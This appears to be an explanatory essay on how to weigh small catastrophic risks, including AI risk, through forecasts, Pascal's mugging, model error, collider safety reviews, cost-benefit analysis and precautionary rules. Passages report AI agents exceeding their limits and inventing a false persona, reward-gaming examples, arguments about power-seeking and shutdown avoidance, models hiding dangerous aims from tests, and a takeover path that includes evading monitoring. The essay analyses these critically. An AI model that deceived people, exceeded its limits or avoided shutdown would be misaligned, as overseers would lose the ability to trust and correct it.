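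Evidence breaks the tie when it is more likely if one of them is right than if the other is. For example, inspectors could compare the number of advanced chips sold with the number in registered data centres, and a large unexplained gap would suggest that development had continued in secret. Some measures also have few plausible ways to backfire. If companies that make synthetic DNA check who is ordering it, legitimate researchers may wait longer, but it is hard to see how the checks would make an epidemic more likely.

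### Asking what a safeguard would achieve

To estimate how much a safeguard would reduce a risk, researchers can ask forecasters to estimate the risk with and without it. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in a 2025 study, summarized in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, on how large language models (LLMs) might help someone start an epidemic. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

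| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protections on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The protections on models included keeping them closed, so that nobody could download and alter them, and stopping users from tricking them into giving forbidden help. Together with the screening, they lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points, which prevents at least 850 expected deaths in a single year. The reduction is nearly three times the 0.3% baseline risk, which is possible because the comparison assumes AI has already made the world more dangerous. A government that gave this scenario a one-in-ten chance would count on a reduction of about 0.085 points from it.

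Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, which strengthens the case for the safeguards. Later evidence weakened that case slightly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters lowered their estimates for 2028 a little after a randomized trial of how much LLMs improve people's laboratory skills. Their estimates also moved noticeably closer together once they had seen the results and one another's forecasts. They said they would consider an outbreak twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement. The 2023 debate on AI extinction produced no such convergence, probably because nobody could run a trial on the main question.

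The MIT researchers also asked their experts for both numbers. The experts' estimate for AI with dangerous capabilities was 9.5 points lower with practical safeguards. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, several risks stayed at 10% or more even with those safeguards, a level the researchers say most risk-governance frameworks would not accept.

Most published forecasts give only one number, which usually takes into account the chance of new precautions. For example, some of the experts behind the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP figures were counting on new protective laws. Suppose a forecaster sees an 80% chance of strict rules and puts the risk at 1% with them and 6% without. The forecaster's overall estimate is 2%, but the rules reduce the risk by 5 points. A politician who rejected the rules because the risk was only 2% would, by the forecaster's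 own estimate, raise it to 6%.

### Forecasts that depend on a policy

The Forecasting Research Institute's white paper on AIRO, its weekly AI-run risk forecasts, includes preliminary forecasts for different policy scenarios. The institute also reported that the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 when the forecasts were based on faster AI progress, set at the upper quarter of each model's own expectations over six months. That would take the September estimate from 0.47% to about 0.67%. A government could not conclude that slowing AI down would remove the extra 0.2 percentage points, because faster progress might come with other changes, such as more spending or weaker rules.

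The same problem can make a helpful law look harmful. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out dangerous or fairly safe.

| | Chance of a strict law | Risk without the law | Risk with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | 80% | 10% | 6% |
| AI is fairly safe | 20% | 1% | 0.5% |

The law lowers the risk in both cases, by an average of 2.25 percentage points. But a perfectly accurate forecaster would give a 4.9% chance of catastrophe if the law passes and 2.8% if it doesn't, because the law mostly passes in the dangerous case.

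The remedy is to compare similar cases by asking about the law separately for dangerous AI and for fairly safe AI. Ten such yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel to assess but not for an AI model. Alexander reports that at least one company already tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works.

Forecasters also need to know exactly what they are comparing. The economist Jason Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, gives a template that specifies the action, the harm, the deadline, the place and the model's causal role. In his example, OpenAI releases a future GPT-7 before June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards, and forecasters estimate the chance that it contributes to an incident with at least a million deaths within the following year. Abaluck would use such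 forecasts to trigger regulation, but acknowledges that they show only that some action is needed, not which one. To estimate how much the safeguards would reduce the risk, a regulator would also need a forecast for the same release with the safeguards in place, and would subtract it from the first.

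## What evidence separates a real small risk from an arbitrary one?

A small risk is real rather than arbitrary when evidence about the world limits what its probability could reasonably be. Five markers help to show whether it does:

- Similar events have happened often enough for people to count them, as with asteroid impacts and epidemics.
- People understand the mechanism and can explain each step that leads to the harm.
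- Precursors have already occurred, such as smaller accidents of the same kind.
- People who gain nothing from raising the alarm, or from dismissing it, reach similar estimates.
- New evidence can move the number, and its supporters can say what would lower it.

A risk can be real without all five. Before 1986 NASA had never lost a space shuttle, but its contractor's engineers understood how cold weather could make the booster seals fail, and they had seen damaged seals after earlier flights. According to *Big Bang, Low Bar*, NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about 1 in 100 per launch. The managers had a launch schedule to keep. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per launch, the chance of losing two or more would have been about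 one in a million.

### Muggers and honest long shots

Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, compares two offers. In one, a shifty man asks for pocket change to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the other, a warlord is withholding medicine from millions of children. In return for the same pocket change, she will release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn seven days from now. Kaczmarek thinks many people would refuse the first offer and accept the second, even if both have the same expected value.

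His explanation is that snow in Los Angeles is rare but fits our best understanding of the world, whereas a working spell would force us to abandon it. He concludes that people may ignore an outcome that could happen only if a theory they scarcely believe were true. This brings back a probability threshold, for theories instead of outcomes, and someone still has to decide where to set it.

The two offers also differ in what the speaker's words prove. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence changes the odds of a claim like this:

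new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

The mugger would make the same speech whether or not he had magical powers, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the speech hardly changes the odds that he has them. He can also promise to save as many lives as he likes. The warlord might be lying about the medicine, but we can estimate the chance of snow from weather records, and it doesn't depend on what she says.

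### A penalty for claims of vast influence

The mugger's claim still starts with some probability above zero, and a large enough promise can outweigh even a tiny one. The economist Robin Hanson proposed lowering that starting probability as the promise grows. If one person decides the fate of *N* others, at most about one person in *N* can be in that position. Before seeing any evidence, you should therefore assume at most about a 1/*N* chance that you are that person. The expected number of lives you could save is then at most about *N* × 1/*N* = 1, however many the mugger promises.

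Evidence can overcome the penalty in ordinary cases. An astronomer who thinks an asteroid is about to hit Earth might affect 8 billion people, so the penalty sets the claim's starting probability at one in 8 billion. Ten independent measurements, each ten times as likely if the asteroid is coming as if it isn't, multiply the odds by 10 billion and bring the probability above one half.

The penalty becomes unreasonable for the largest numbers. Yudkowsky's tower of four threes has trillions of digits, and no evidence a human could gather would outweigh a penalty of that size. Yudkowsky objected that even someone who watched the mugger tear open the sky would have to keep disbelieving him.

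In AI policy, the penalty mostly affects arguments that count future generations. A claim that our choices decide whether 10^16 people will ever live starts with a probability of one in 10^16. The penalty is less of an obstacle to the claim that a government can affect the safety of everyone now alive, since nuclear-armed governments already can.

### Karnofsky's sceptical prior

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a correction that depends on how weak the evidence is. In GiveWell's *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)*, he argued that people should combine an estimate with a prior, meaning what they believed before they saw it. If both follow bell curves, the result is a weighted average:

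adjusted value = (*m*/*s*² + *e*/*r*²) / (1/*s*² + 1/*r*²)

Here *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, *e* is the new estimate, and *r* is the estimate's typical error. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Estimate | Typical error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

A well-supported estimate of 10 shrinks to 5, but an estimate whose error is as large as the estimate itself loses nearly all its value, and larger estimates of this kind lose even more. Pascal's mugger therefore gains nothing by exaggerating. Karnofsky argued against appeals of the form "if there's even a chance" and did not claim to have refuted all work on existential risk.

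The weak point in shrinking large estimates toward a prior is the choice of prior. A bell curve makes huge values almost impossible, but a few inventions and vaccines have done enormously more good than most projects. A prior that allows for such cases shrinks large estimates much less. The choice of prior can also settle the AI debate in advance, since someone who starts out believing that new technologies never end civilizations will shrink any estimate of AI risk to almost nothing.

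GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* recommends more hesitation when the reasoning is shakier, even after someone has adjusted the probability. This advice suits a donor choosing between charities, but it is less helpful to a government that must either allow or restrict a dangerous technology, because both choices may rest on shaky reasoning.

### Ignoring what would be abnormal

In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Martin Smith (2022) proposes that people may ignore outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal given their evidence, whatever their probability, and use expected value for the rest. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. It would be abnormal for a 20-minute bus ride to take an hour, because something must have gone wrong, such as a breakdown. If a poker opponent beats three of a kind, that isn't abnormal, because good luck is enough to explain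 it.

The rule explains judgments that probabilities alone cannot. Most people would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, despite a slight risk of killing someone on the way. They would not get the painkillers by entering a stranger in a lottery where one ticket means death, even if the lottery had enough tickets to be safer than the drive. A fatal crash would need an explanation, such as failed brakes, but the death ticket could be drawn as easily as any other. The rule also lets Smith dismiss a stranger who demands his wallet and threatens nuclear war, because only an extraordinary story could explain how the stranger controlled nuclear weapons.

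Splitting a danger into many small ones does not remove it from consideration under this rule, because a combined outcome is exactly as normal as its most normal part. But this creates a problem that Smith leaves open. Suppose a damaged roof rests on 20 supports and will fall if any of them fails. Engineers have tested every support, so any single failure would be abnormal. Under the rule, a collapse would therefore be abnormal too. Yet if each support independently has a 2% chance of failing, the roof has a 33% chance of falling.

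Lundgren and Stefánsson raised three more objections, and Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, replied to them:

- The rule can rank two actions equally although one is worse in an abnormal case and better in none. Smith would break such ties by ordinary expected value.
- It may let people ignore rare diseases that are cheap to treat, such as early Lyme disease. Smith answers that a tick bite or a rash would make the disease less abnormal, and that ignoring it without any such sign is reasonable.
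- It may let people ignore severe dangers, such as building materials that give off a lot of radon, a radioactive gas. Smith answers that a low average level does not make a high level abnormal, so the danger counts until someone has tested the materials.

Smith accepts that the rule will sometimes exclude even nuclear war from consideration. If it never did, a shopper might have to choose a supermarket based on the chance of hitting a diplomat's car on the way and starting a nuclear war.

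The rule gives no clear answer for AI. The sceptics in the 2023 debate expected the world to keep changing slowly, so they thought a takeover would need a special explanation. The worried group could reply that it would be stranger for humans to keep control of systems far more capable than themselves.

### When the calculation may be wrong

Model error, which made Fouchier's estimate for his laboratory hard to believe, can affect any very low probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the total risk as:

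P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk is 1% if it is.

1. If the argument is sound, it contributes about one in a billion.
2. The possibility of a flaw contributes 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000.
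3. The total is about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the report's figure.

Assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially harsh. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The flaw may be in the theory, in the model that applies it to the case, or in the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundredth of its true age, without knowing about the heat from radioactive decay.

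The possibility of a mistake matters most for very low and very high estimates of AI risk. It matters much less for a risk of 10%, which it might turn into 10.001%. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 was one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that their reasoning is wrong, and the risk in that case is 1%, the total rises to about 1 in 10,000. Similarly, if an argument for a 99.99% chance of doom has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 20% if it is flawed, the total falls to 92%.

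### The safety of particle colliders

Physicists faced this problem when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes particles together at nearly the speed of light. People worried that the collider might make a black hole that swallowed the Earth, tip empty space into a lower-energy state that spread outward, or create a strangelet, a clump of exotic matter that would turn ordinary matter into more of itself. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* found no reason to delay the collider's start.

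The best evidence for safety is that similar collisions happen in nature all the time. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) studied the larger collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. They calculated that more than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least the energy of its collisions had struck the Earth since it formed. The collider was due to produce about 10^17 collisions in each of its two main detectors. Cosmic rays had therefore already produced the equivalent of the whole programme about 100,000 times on Earth and about a billion times on the Sun.

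The comparison has a gap. Anything a cosmic ray creates flies on at great speed and may leave the Earth before it does harm, whereas a collider's products are slower and could stay. Ellis and colleagues answered with several arguments, each of which would still help if the one before it failed:

1. Tiny black holes should decay almost at once.
2. If they did not, most would carry an electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, which are both still here.
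3. Even uncharged ones would either grow too slowly to matter for billions of years or have visibly affected white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them.

In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found another gap in the safety case. If such disasters often destroyed planets, only people on planets that happened to survive could study the record, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion a year. By then, RHIC had been running for five years on the uncorrected safety case.

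An earlier calculation had put the risk of a strangelet disaster at RHIC below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues noted that the calculation took about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the CERN review, once spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 (*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, 2017), but no human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

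Four of the CERN review's five authors worked at CERN, so it lacked independent support. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) wanted scientists to agree on acceptable risk limits well before an experiment and to involve experts with no stake in it. He calculated that a collider's yearly risk would have to be no more than about 10^−15 to match existing radiation policy, even without counting future lives. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* similarly calls for a devil's advocate to look for flaws in the safety case.

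But outsiders can check the cosmic-ray evidence, and the later arguments do not all depend on the same physics. Ord and colleagues agreed that independent arguments reduce the danger of a shared mistake, though in 2008 they still wanted more analysis before the collider started.

### Why invented fears stay small

Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't rule out every action, even if any safety argument might be flawed. For example, they say nobody knows of a way that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so refusing to drop it seems just as likely to do so, and the two dangers cancel.

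The formula raises the estimated risk only if P(X|not A), the risk when the safety argument fails, is substantial. That figure was 1% in the example above, but if it were one in a billion, the total would stay at about one in a billion. Anyone who warns of a disaster must therefore give a reason to think the action makes it more likely than inaction does. That reason can be a known mechanism or a precursor, but not just a vivid story.

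As with the many gods in Pascal's wager, the opposing possibilities may not cancel out exactly. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (Kent, 2026) adds that before acting on a large expected loss, people should be confident that the probability is at least some stated figure and should look for other dangers with an equal or larger expected loss.

### AI against the five markers

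| Marker | Asteroid impact | Collider disaster | AI takeover | Mugger's threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency record | Craters and sky surveys | Cosmic-ray collisions, with no known disaster | None | None |
| Mechanism | Well-tested physics | Speculative physics | Early steps understood, later ones disputed | None |
| Precursors | Smaller impacts | None | Agents that deceive people or exceed their limits | None |
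| Independent support | Separate centres calculate similar odds | Partial | Some, with widely different estimates | None |
| Movable number | Yes, with each observation | Yes, with new physics or a flaw in the argument | In part | No |

Each side can argue that the other's interests make its support less independent. *Big Bang, Low Bar* criticizes a 2023 *Nature* editorial for dismissing warnings of AI catastrophe as fearmongering that helps technology firms, even though leading academics such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley had given such warnings. Superforecasters have no AI product to sell, and in the 2022 tournament they rated an AI catastrophe much less likely than the AI experts did, but they still considered the probability far from negligible.

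The newest evidence comes from precursors. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents acted outside the limits people had set for them. In Christiano's example, an agent invented a false persona. Earlier warnings about deceptive agents relied much more on theory and simple experiments.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains why incidents like these do not establish the larger claim. The usual argument is that many AI systems will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad answers that money would help with many of his own goals, but he does not rob banks, because he also cares about other people and the law. To support a forecast of catastrophe, the argument must show that AI systems would go as far as permanently disempowering humanity to get power.

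The examples that Thorstad reviews fall far short of that. An agent trained to water tomatoes put a bucket over its head so it could not see the dry ones, and another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys instead. More capable systems understand instructions better. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused for sensible moral reasons.

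That refusal is weak evidence about the agents of 2026, because a model may answer an ethical question well and still deceive someone during a long task. But Thorstad's main objection still holds, because an agent that lies to finish a task has not shown that it wants to rule the world.

Thorstad also criticizes a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In their model, shutdown leaves an agent with only one possible future, so most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes favor avoiding shutdown. Thorstad imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose Dreamland. If that seems absurd, counting possible rewards is a poor guide to what a trained system will do. Experiments on how training shapes behavior would be more informative.

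Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish their conclusion, which leaves open how likely it is. Someone who gives the power-seeking argument a 10% chance of being right, and catastrophe a 30% chance if it is, should still put the risk from this source alone at 3%.

### From incident to catastrophe

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist that evidence for one step toward catastrophe does not support the whole path. The evidence for each step toward an AI takeover is roughly as follows.

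| Step | Evidence so far | What rests on argument |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deceives people or exceeds its limits | Incidents in 2026 | How often more capable agents will do so |
| People fail to notice or stop it in time | Tests of monitoring can measure this | Whether the results will hold for more capable agents |
| AI could overpower human institutions | Rapid progress on many tasks | Whether skill at tasks gives that much power |
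| AI seeks power on that scale | No clear case | Nearly the whole step |
| Humanity cannot resist or recover | No case involving AI | The whole step |

This limits how much an incident should change an estimate. If someone had given the first step a 50% chance and now considers it certain, their estimate for the whole path doubles. It rises further only if the incident also makes a later step seem more likely.

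A claim of extinction risk needs an additional argument, because people live in many places and some might survive even a global disaster. Deliberate misuse, such as starting an epidemic with AI's help, has better evidence behind it. Epidemics have a long record, laboratory accidents are precursors, and trials can measure how much AI helps a novice. That evidence supports a risk of mass death much more than a risk of extinction.

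### Could evidence count against the fear?

Critics object that nobody could falsify the claim that AI will destroy humanity, because a disaster could still follow any number of safe years. Supporters can also explain away an AI system's good behaviour, since a system that planned to disempower people would have reason to hide its plan. If they count both good and bad behaviour as evidence of danger, no observation can lower their estimate of the risk.

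The objection succeeds against anyone who reasons that way, but a test can raise or lower the probability of danger. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous hidden aims, and a test flags half of such models and 5% of harmless ones. A flagged model is then 53% likely to be dangerous, and a model that passes is 5.5% likely to be. Anyone who accepts the 53% must also accept the 5.5%. If dangerous models passed as often as harmless ones, neither result would change the 10%.

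Sienicki and Sienicki accept that nobody can run an experiment on human extinction. They propose measuring the chances that people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, that they then stop it, and that essential services recover after a disruption. These measurements would test parts of the path to catastrophe, but the results might not apply to more capable systems.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, give some reason to think evidence could help. They used language models to analyse 209 conclusions about existential risk from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mostly about what will happen and what would cause it, and rarely about present facts. Their disagreements included how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from failures. We will learn the answers to some of these questions, though perhaps too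 late to be useful.

Forecasts with dates are easier to test. Suppose an observer finds Christiano's 50% and a sceptic's 1% equally credible as estimates of the chance of an AI takeover within three years of full-speed development. If those years pass without a takeover, the observer's confidence in Christiano's figure should fall from 50% to 34%.

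## Which decision rules guard against catastrophe without fanaticism?

Cost-benefit analysis is the best way to guard against catastrophe without fanaticism when someone can estimate how much a policy would lower the risk, because a sacrifice that makes sense for a reduction of 1 in 100 rarely makes sense for one of 1 in a million. When nobody can make that estimate, officials can use a precautionary rule, but it needs conditions on the evidence and the cost, or it turns into Pascal's wager.

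### Counting only people now alive

American agencies value a life at about $10 million, based on how much money people accept in return for taking small risks. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 to take on a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, they receive $10 million in total, and one of them will die on average. Applying this figure to 340 million Americans gives the following values.

| Reduction in the chance that everyone dies | Value to Americans now alive |
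|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $3.4 trillion |
| 1 in a million | $3.4 billion |
| 1 in a billion | $3.4 million |

A Pascalian mugger cannot exploit this rule, because the number of living people limits how much harm he can threaten. The method is less reliable for large risks. People cannot pay more than they have, yet it values the whole population at $3.4 quadrillion, more than 100 times what the country produces in a year.

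In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the method to a package of American programmes against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and put the chance of one at about 1.85% per decade. They assume the package would cost $400 billion over ten years and lower that chance by 0.1 percentage points.

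1. In such a catastrophe, each American has at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying, so the package saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
2. At $7 million each, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the benefit comes only at the end of the decade and loses 7% of its value for each year of waiting, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes even without counting future generations. It would fail if it lowered the risk by less than about 1 in 1,600, so unlike a Pascalian argument, this one depends on how large the probability is. Its weak point is the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley call that a low bar and think 0.5 is closer to the truth, but they have no data on what the programmes would achieve.

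Only about $10 billion of the package would go to AI safety and governance. On the same assumptions, that part would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 65,000. That reduction is roughly a tenth of the risk per decade implied by the sceptics' estimate in the 2023 debate.

### How much to spend on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers AI alone. He starts from the 2020 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. His model supposes a single 1% chance, ten years from now, that AI kills everyone. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The model values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations.

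With these figures, the best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the risk is 0.1% and everything else stays the same, the best policy is to spend nothing. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other values, including risks from zero to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the simulations.

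Spending 15.8% of GDP a year is hard to reconcile with valuing a life at $10 million. GDP is about $85,000 per person, so ten years of spending at that rate costs each person about $134,000, while cutting their risk of death by 0.33 percentage points is worth only $33,000. The model probably treats the ten years of spending as if it were one year's when comparing it with the value of life. If all ten years count, the first dollar buys about 41 cents' worth of safety, and the best level of spending in the main case is zero.

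Whether safety work is worth the money depends heavily on how much it reduces the risk. Jones's figures imply that $1 billion removes about a thousandth of 1% of the risk, while Kosonen assumed that it removes 1%, about 800 times as much. At a 1% risk, Jones's figures don't justify any spending, but some would be worthwhile if safety work were three times as effective as Jones supposes. Nobody has measured its effectiveness well enough to choose between these figures.

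### What the living would risk for a cure

Counting only people now alive can also justify taking large risks. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) asks what one-time chance of extinction people should accept if AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year. Under one common assumption about how much people value extra income, the answer is 33%. If they care less about extra income once they are rich, it drops to 2% or lower. But if AI would also halve death rates, even these more cautious people should accept a risk of about 25%.

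The arithmetic treats a death from AI as no worse than a death from cancer, whether people die one by one or all together. Most people would disagree, because extinction also ends everything that would have come after. Shulman and Thornley suggest valuing that concern at the amount citizens would pay to address it. If each American would give $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could rebuild civilization. This approach gives future people some weight but doesn't justify unlimited sacrifices by the living.

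### When the expected loss has no limit

Cost-benefit analysis assumes that the expected loss is finite. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that for some catastrophes it isn't. He proved what he called the dismal theorem, which concerns dangers with fat tails, where extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse. Weitzman thought fat tails were hard to avoid when people have little data, because a short record can't rule out that the true range of outcomes is much wider than the range seen so far.

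The economist William Nordhaus gave a simpler version in his reply. Let *c* be consumption (what people have to live on) as a share of today's level. Suppose the probability of consumption falling to *c* or below is proportional to *c*^(*k*+1) at very low levels, and the harm is proportional to *c*^(1−*α*). A lower *k* means a fatter tail, and a higher *α* means people fear destitution more. The table shows what happens each time we halve *c*.

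| Values | Probability | Harm | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1.5, *α* = 2.5 | Falls to 1/5.7 | Grows 2.8 times | Halves |
| *k* = 1, *α* = 3.5 | Falls to 1/4 | Grows 5.7 times | Grows 1.4 times |

In the first case, the contributions add up to a finite total. In the second, each worse outcome adds more than the last, so the expected loss is infinite. Any policy that removed the tail would then be worth adopting, no matter what we had to give up for it.

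An analyst can avoid the infinity by setting a floor below which consumption cannot fall, but then the answer depends on the floor. Weitzman gives an example with *α* = 2. If a catastrophe has a 1 in 200 chance of cutting consumption to a floor of a thousandth of today's level, people should give up 83% of consumption to prevent it. If the chance is one in a million, the same formula gives 0.1%. But if the floor is also lowered to a millionth of today's level, the formula gives 50%. Lowering the floor offsets the small probability, just as the mugger offsets it by adding zeros to the payoff he promises.

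Weitzman wanted people to judge each danger by how well existing knowledge bounds the possible damage. He did not conclude that they should spend everything they have, and he listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen comparable catastrophic risks. In a later exchange with Nordhaus, Weitzman (2011) stressed that he cared more about the simple ideas behind the argument than about its technical form.

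Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that the dismal theorem requires both a very fat tail and people who treat zero consumption as infinitely bad. Such people would be fanatical, willing to pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting Earth were 10^−1,000,000. Nordhaus also examined economic collapses in 188 countries since 1950 and found a tail too thin for the theorem to apply unless people were unusually averse to risk. This is weak evidence about extinction, because every collapse in the data left survivors. *Testing the dismal theorem* found that two of three standard economic models of climate change did not support the theorem, and that the third did so only under some assumptions.

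His other objection, which matters more for policy, is that the theorem describes the size of a danger but doesn't compare actions. If no available policy could prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes don't affect the comparison between policies, however terrible they are.

Nordhaus also describes a practical check. Suppose officials set building rules for the worst earthquake expected in 100 years, then repeat the analysis for the worst in 1,000 years and in 10,000. If the safe distance from the fault settles at 100 metres, the remote cases don't matter, but if it keeps growing, the analysis has no stable answer. An analysis of AI risk that counts only living people passes this check, because the worst outcome it can include is all of them dying. An analysis that also counts future people may never settle if the number it includes keeps rising, for example from 10^16 to 10^30.

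### Why catastrophes cannot be judged one at a time

A policy can pass a cost-benefit test on its own but fail it once society has paid for another policy. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) imagine two disasters that will each halve consumption at some future date. Society can prevent either by giving up 35% of its consumption both now and at that date. Preventing either one is worth 40% if the other is still expected, so both policies seem to pass. But preventing both is worth only 60% in total, not 80%. Once society has paid to prevent one, preventing the other is worth a third of the remaining consumption, which is less than the 35% it costs, so the best choice is to prevent only one.

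Martin and Pindyck then tried rough figures for seven dangers. In one version, society should prevent five and accept earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. If society is more averse to severe losses, it should prevent the climate catastrophe but accept bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes, even though preventing each of those three would be worth the cost if considered alone. They call the numbers speculative, and AI was not on the list.

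The effect matters only when the policies are expensive enough to make society noticeably poorer. A testing programme that costs a few billion dollars wouldn't require anyone to reconsider flood defences, but a global halt to AI development would compete with every other large precaution and might also remove a tool for dealing with the other dangers.

The benefits of policies can overlap even when the policies are cheap. Shulman and Thornley give an example in which an engineered epidemic has a 10% chance of starting and then a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. Halving either chance alone cuts the risk by half a percentage point, but once one has been halved, halving the other cuts it by only another quarter of a point. An agency that credited each safeguard with half a point would overstate their combined effect.

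### Precaution when nobody trusts the numbers

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require protection before anyone has proved a harm. The mildest appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, under which governments may not postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage because they lack full scientific certainty. Almost everyone can accept this rule, but it doesn't settle which measures are worth taking.

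A stronger version would forbid anything that might cause serious harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that such a rule forbids every option, including doing nothing. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he doubts that it gives any helpful guidance, because regulation carries risks too. For AI, the rule would forbid a release that might lead to disaster, but it would also forbid blocking a release if that might keep a cure from dying patients.

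Sunstein (2006) later defended a narrower rule in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, supporting protection against worst cases when they would be catastrophic, for three reasons. People often fail to grasp the size of a catastrophe's expected loss. Politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits come much later. Sometimes nobody can assign probabilities at all, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. Under the first reason, officials still need to estimate an expected loss, so the rule corrects cost-benefit analysis more than it replaces it.

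The usual rule for Knightian uncertainty is maximin, choosing the option with the best worst case. Suppose one option leads to either great wealth or extinction, and another leads to modest comfort or mild hardship. Maximin favors the second, however unlikely extinction is. In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein called the rule appealing whenever uncertainty is present, but in *Maximin* (2020) he calls it "a terrible idea" for most regulation because it would usually leave people worse off. He still finds it attractive in some cases, such as when the worst outcome is very bad and not improbable. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* raises the possibility that AI involves Knightian uncertainty.

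The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on John Rawls's theory of justice, proposed in 2006 that people should use maximin only when four things are true:

- They have no reliable probabilities.
- They care relatively little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The last condition excludes the mugger's magic powers. The second is the hardest for AI policy to meet. A rich and healthy person might not mind missing out on faster growth, but a patient with an incurable disease could lose everything by waiting. Gardiner's rule also doesn't say how realistic an outcome must be, so applying it still requires a rough judgment of likelihood.

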